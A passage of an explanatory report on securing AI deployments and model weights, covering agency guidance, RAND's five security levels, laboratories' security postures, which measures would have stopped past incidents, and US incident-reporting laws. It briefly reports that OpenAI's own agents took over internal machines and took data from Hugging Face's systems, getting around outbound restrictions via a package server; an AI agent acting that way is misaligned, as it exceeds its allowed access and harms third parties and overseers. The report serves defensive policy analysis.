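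Pell could follow this advice by holding every refund until the next working day, so that staff could cancel a false one before the money left, though honest customers would have to wait too. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* notes that the agencies intended the advice for governments and critical infrastructure, but predicts that others will adopt it.

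| Document | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Published April 2024 | No |
| UK code of practice | Published January 2025 | No |
| US-led guide to AI data security | Published May 2025 | No |
| ETSI's standard | Adopted December 2025; national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| NIST's AI security profile | Preliminary draft | No |
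| NIST's control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | No |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Published May 2026 | No |

### RAND's five levels for protecting model weights

A developer can't recall a stolen model the way Pell can cancel a stolen key. The research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently.

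RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. RAND interviewed 32 experts and combined their views on how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. It defined five security levels, one for each class. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks.

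| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Second login step, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, decoys |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Encrypted memory, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
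| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

A developer can't make up for a gap in one area by doing better in another. Strong software security won't help if a less protected copy of the weights is on an old server. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so strangers could still use an SL5 developer's model with a customer's stolen key.

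The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

The argument for such a limit is that a model's weights are far larger than its answers. If the weights filled two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte a second. The slower connection could still carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes a token. The experts who objected expected severe harm to legitimate work, and researchers often need to move far more than text. The limit seems well suited to machines that only answer customers' questions, but much harder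 to apply to those used for research.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". A non-profit task force of engineers and security specialists is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft, and it concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised chips. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Model weights would stay in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

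This kind of isolation is less effective at protecting the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, extends the five levels to developers' research methods. Someone can reveal such a method in a short conversation, so a slow network connection doesn't prevent it from leaking.

### Where the laboratories stand

No developer publishes an independent rating of its own level, so the available assessments are personal judgements. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, estimated in a talk that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) describes the leading laboratories as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but gives no source for this. It also identifies some SL4 measures, such as Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run on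 certain machines.

That rating may be too high. The same article reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but in July OpenAI's own agents took over machines inside the company. Both events suggest weak control over people and programs with inside access, though neither shows that anyone could have copied a model's weights.

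In its public roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October, it had prototyped its main work under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had mostly measured the loss of productivity and had not concentrated on matching physical security.

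### Which measures would have helped

The table below compares seven common measures with the cases in the earlier sections. The entries are judgements based on how each attack worked. "Prevented" means the attack would have failed in the form it took, though a determined attacker might have found another method.

| Measure | Prevented | Shortened or limited | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login requirement | Use of open Ollama servers; takeover of Ray clusters | July intrusion, by denying the agents one outside machine | Stolen cloud keys; LiteLLM; EchoLeak |
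| Private network | Use of open Ollama servers; takeover of Ray clusters | – | Stolen cloud keys; LiteLLM; EchoLeak |
| Short-lived credentials | March upload to LiteLLM, by the route used; thefts with old exposed keys | Storm-2139; July intrusion | CrowdStrike's two-minute burst; Ollama; Ray; EchoLeak |
| Spending limits | – | Bills from stolen cloud keys | Ollama; Ray; LiteLLM; EchoLeak |
| Outbound restrictions | Theft of secrets by the March LiteLLM malware | Mining and remote control on Ray clusters | Stolen cloud keys; EchoLeak; July intrusion |
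| Version control with pinned versions | March LiteLLM infection | – | Ollama; Ray; stolen cloud keys; EchoLeak |
| Prompt logging | Some thefts by people who avoided logged accounts | Ollama; stolen cloud keys; EchoLeak, if somebody read the full log | Ray; LiteLLM; July intrusion |

A login and a private network each prevent the same two cases, so a deployer with both is still protected if one fails. In the July intrusion, the package server gave the agents a way around outbound restrictions, and logging didn't help because OpenAI wasn't checking the logs.

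None of the seven would have protected a customer of Replicate from the flaw that Wiz found, because only the host could properly isolate its customers from one another. None would have stopped the spies who used Claude Code either, since they had their own accounts.

The 2024 guide recommends logins, firewalls, version control and logs, but not spending limits, and it barely covers how long credentials should last. Stolen keys caused the largest known bills in these cases, so following only that guide would leave a deployer poorly protected against the most expensive kind of theft. Pell should start with a login and a hard spending limit, then pin its software versions. All three could take less than a day. A list of approved outbound addresses would take longer because someone has to find out which ones the gateway needs. A prompt log is easy to turn on and may deter a thief, but it will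 not shorten an attack until Pell has someone to read it or software that raises an alert.

### Adoption, and three objections

Following the guidance leaves no public record, so it is hard to tell how many organisations do. Internet scans give a partial view. Two years after the agencies recommended logins, nearly one in ten of the LiteLLM gateways that Wiz scanned had a default master key or no master key. However, many of these deployers were outside the guide's intended audience and may never have heard of it.

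Changes to software can protect deployers who don't read guidance. Once Ray's developers turned its login on by default, deployers who installed the new version got a login even if they didn't know about the risk. The agencies recognise this and advise deployers to prefer products that are "secure by design", but a deployer has little influence over the makers of free software such as Ollama, which still has no login.

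One objection to the guidance is that following it takes too many resources. Pell, with twelve staff, can't reserve special computers for administrators or have two people approve every sensitive step. But the agencies tell readers to adapt the advice to their own risks, and the measures that would have prevented the most cases here require few resources. The objection applies much more strongly to RAND's higher levels. Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks by four and a half months to concentrate on basic improvements that it expected to do more for safety in the near term. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that proposals that ignore such constraints will lead to "further inertia", and recommends starting with the most dangerous models that companies use internally.

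Critics can also fairly call much of the guidance vague. ETSI requires deployers to "identify appropriate measures" to secure their interfaces, but does not explicitly tell them to require a login. Two companies could both claim to comply, one with strong logins and the other with a firewall that somebody later misconfigures. RAND's researchers note that people can follow a flexible framework and remain insecure, while a detailed one can distract them from the risks particular to their own systems. ETSI has tried to address this by putting examples and assessment methods in separate documents, which it can update more easily. A short list of fixed rules would be more useful to a small deployer than either kind of framework.

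The third objection is that nobody has to comply. Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that doesn't, which is a good argument for common rules. Contracts and courts can still give voluntary guidance some force. ETSI requires deployers to examine a supplier's security before using it, and Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells companies to anticipate rising compliance expectations and keep records they can defend. This will work best for large customers such as banks, which can refuse to buy from a careless host, while Pell has to accept the host's standard terms.

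### Reporting laws in California and New York

California and New York have gone beyond guidance with laws that require the largest developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026 that the act applies to developers that make leading models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

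These laws would have covered few of the cases described here. Deployers like Pell have no duties under them, and neither do hosts that don't develop leading models. Even for developers, SB 53 counts theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy could copy a model without the developer having to report it. In June 2026, Anthropic recommended that national rules make weight theft reportable. That is the better rule, because the harm from a stolen model may come months later, too late for a warning to help.

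In both states, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so even a short deadline can achieve little if the developer is slow to notice. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents first took data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI realised this nine days later, on 20 July, and announced it the next day. The intrusion injured nobody, so it may not have been reportable. If it was, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, 12 days after the theft, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, so OpenAI's announcement would have met either one.

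A deadline can help when a developer knows about an incident and keeps quiet. But both laws require developers to report to the state, which may not tell the victim in time to replace stolen credentials. They also give developers a slight incentive to monitor less, since they would then find fewer incidents to report. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring developers to check specified records at fixed intervals.
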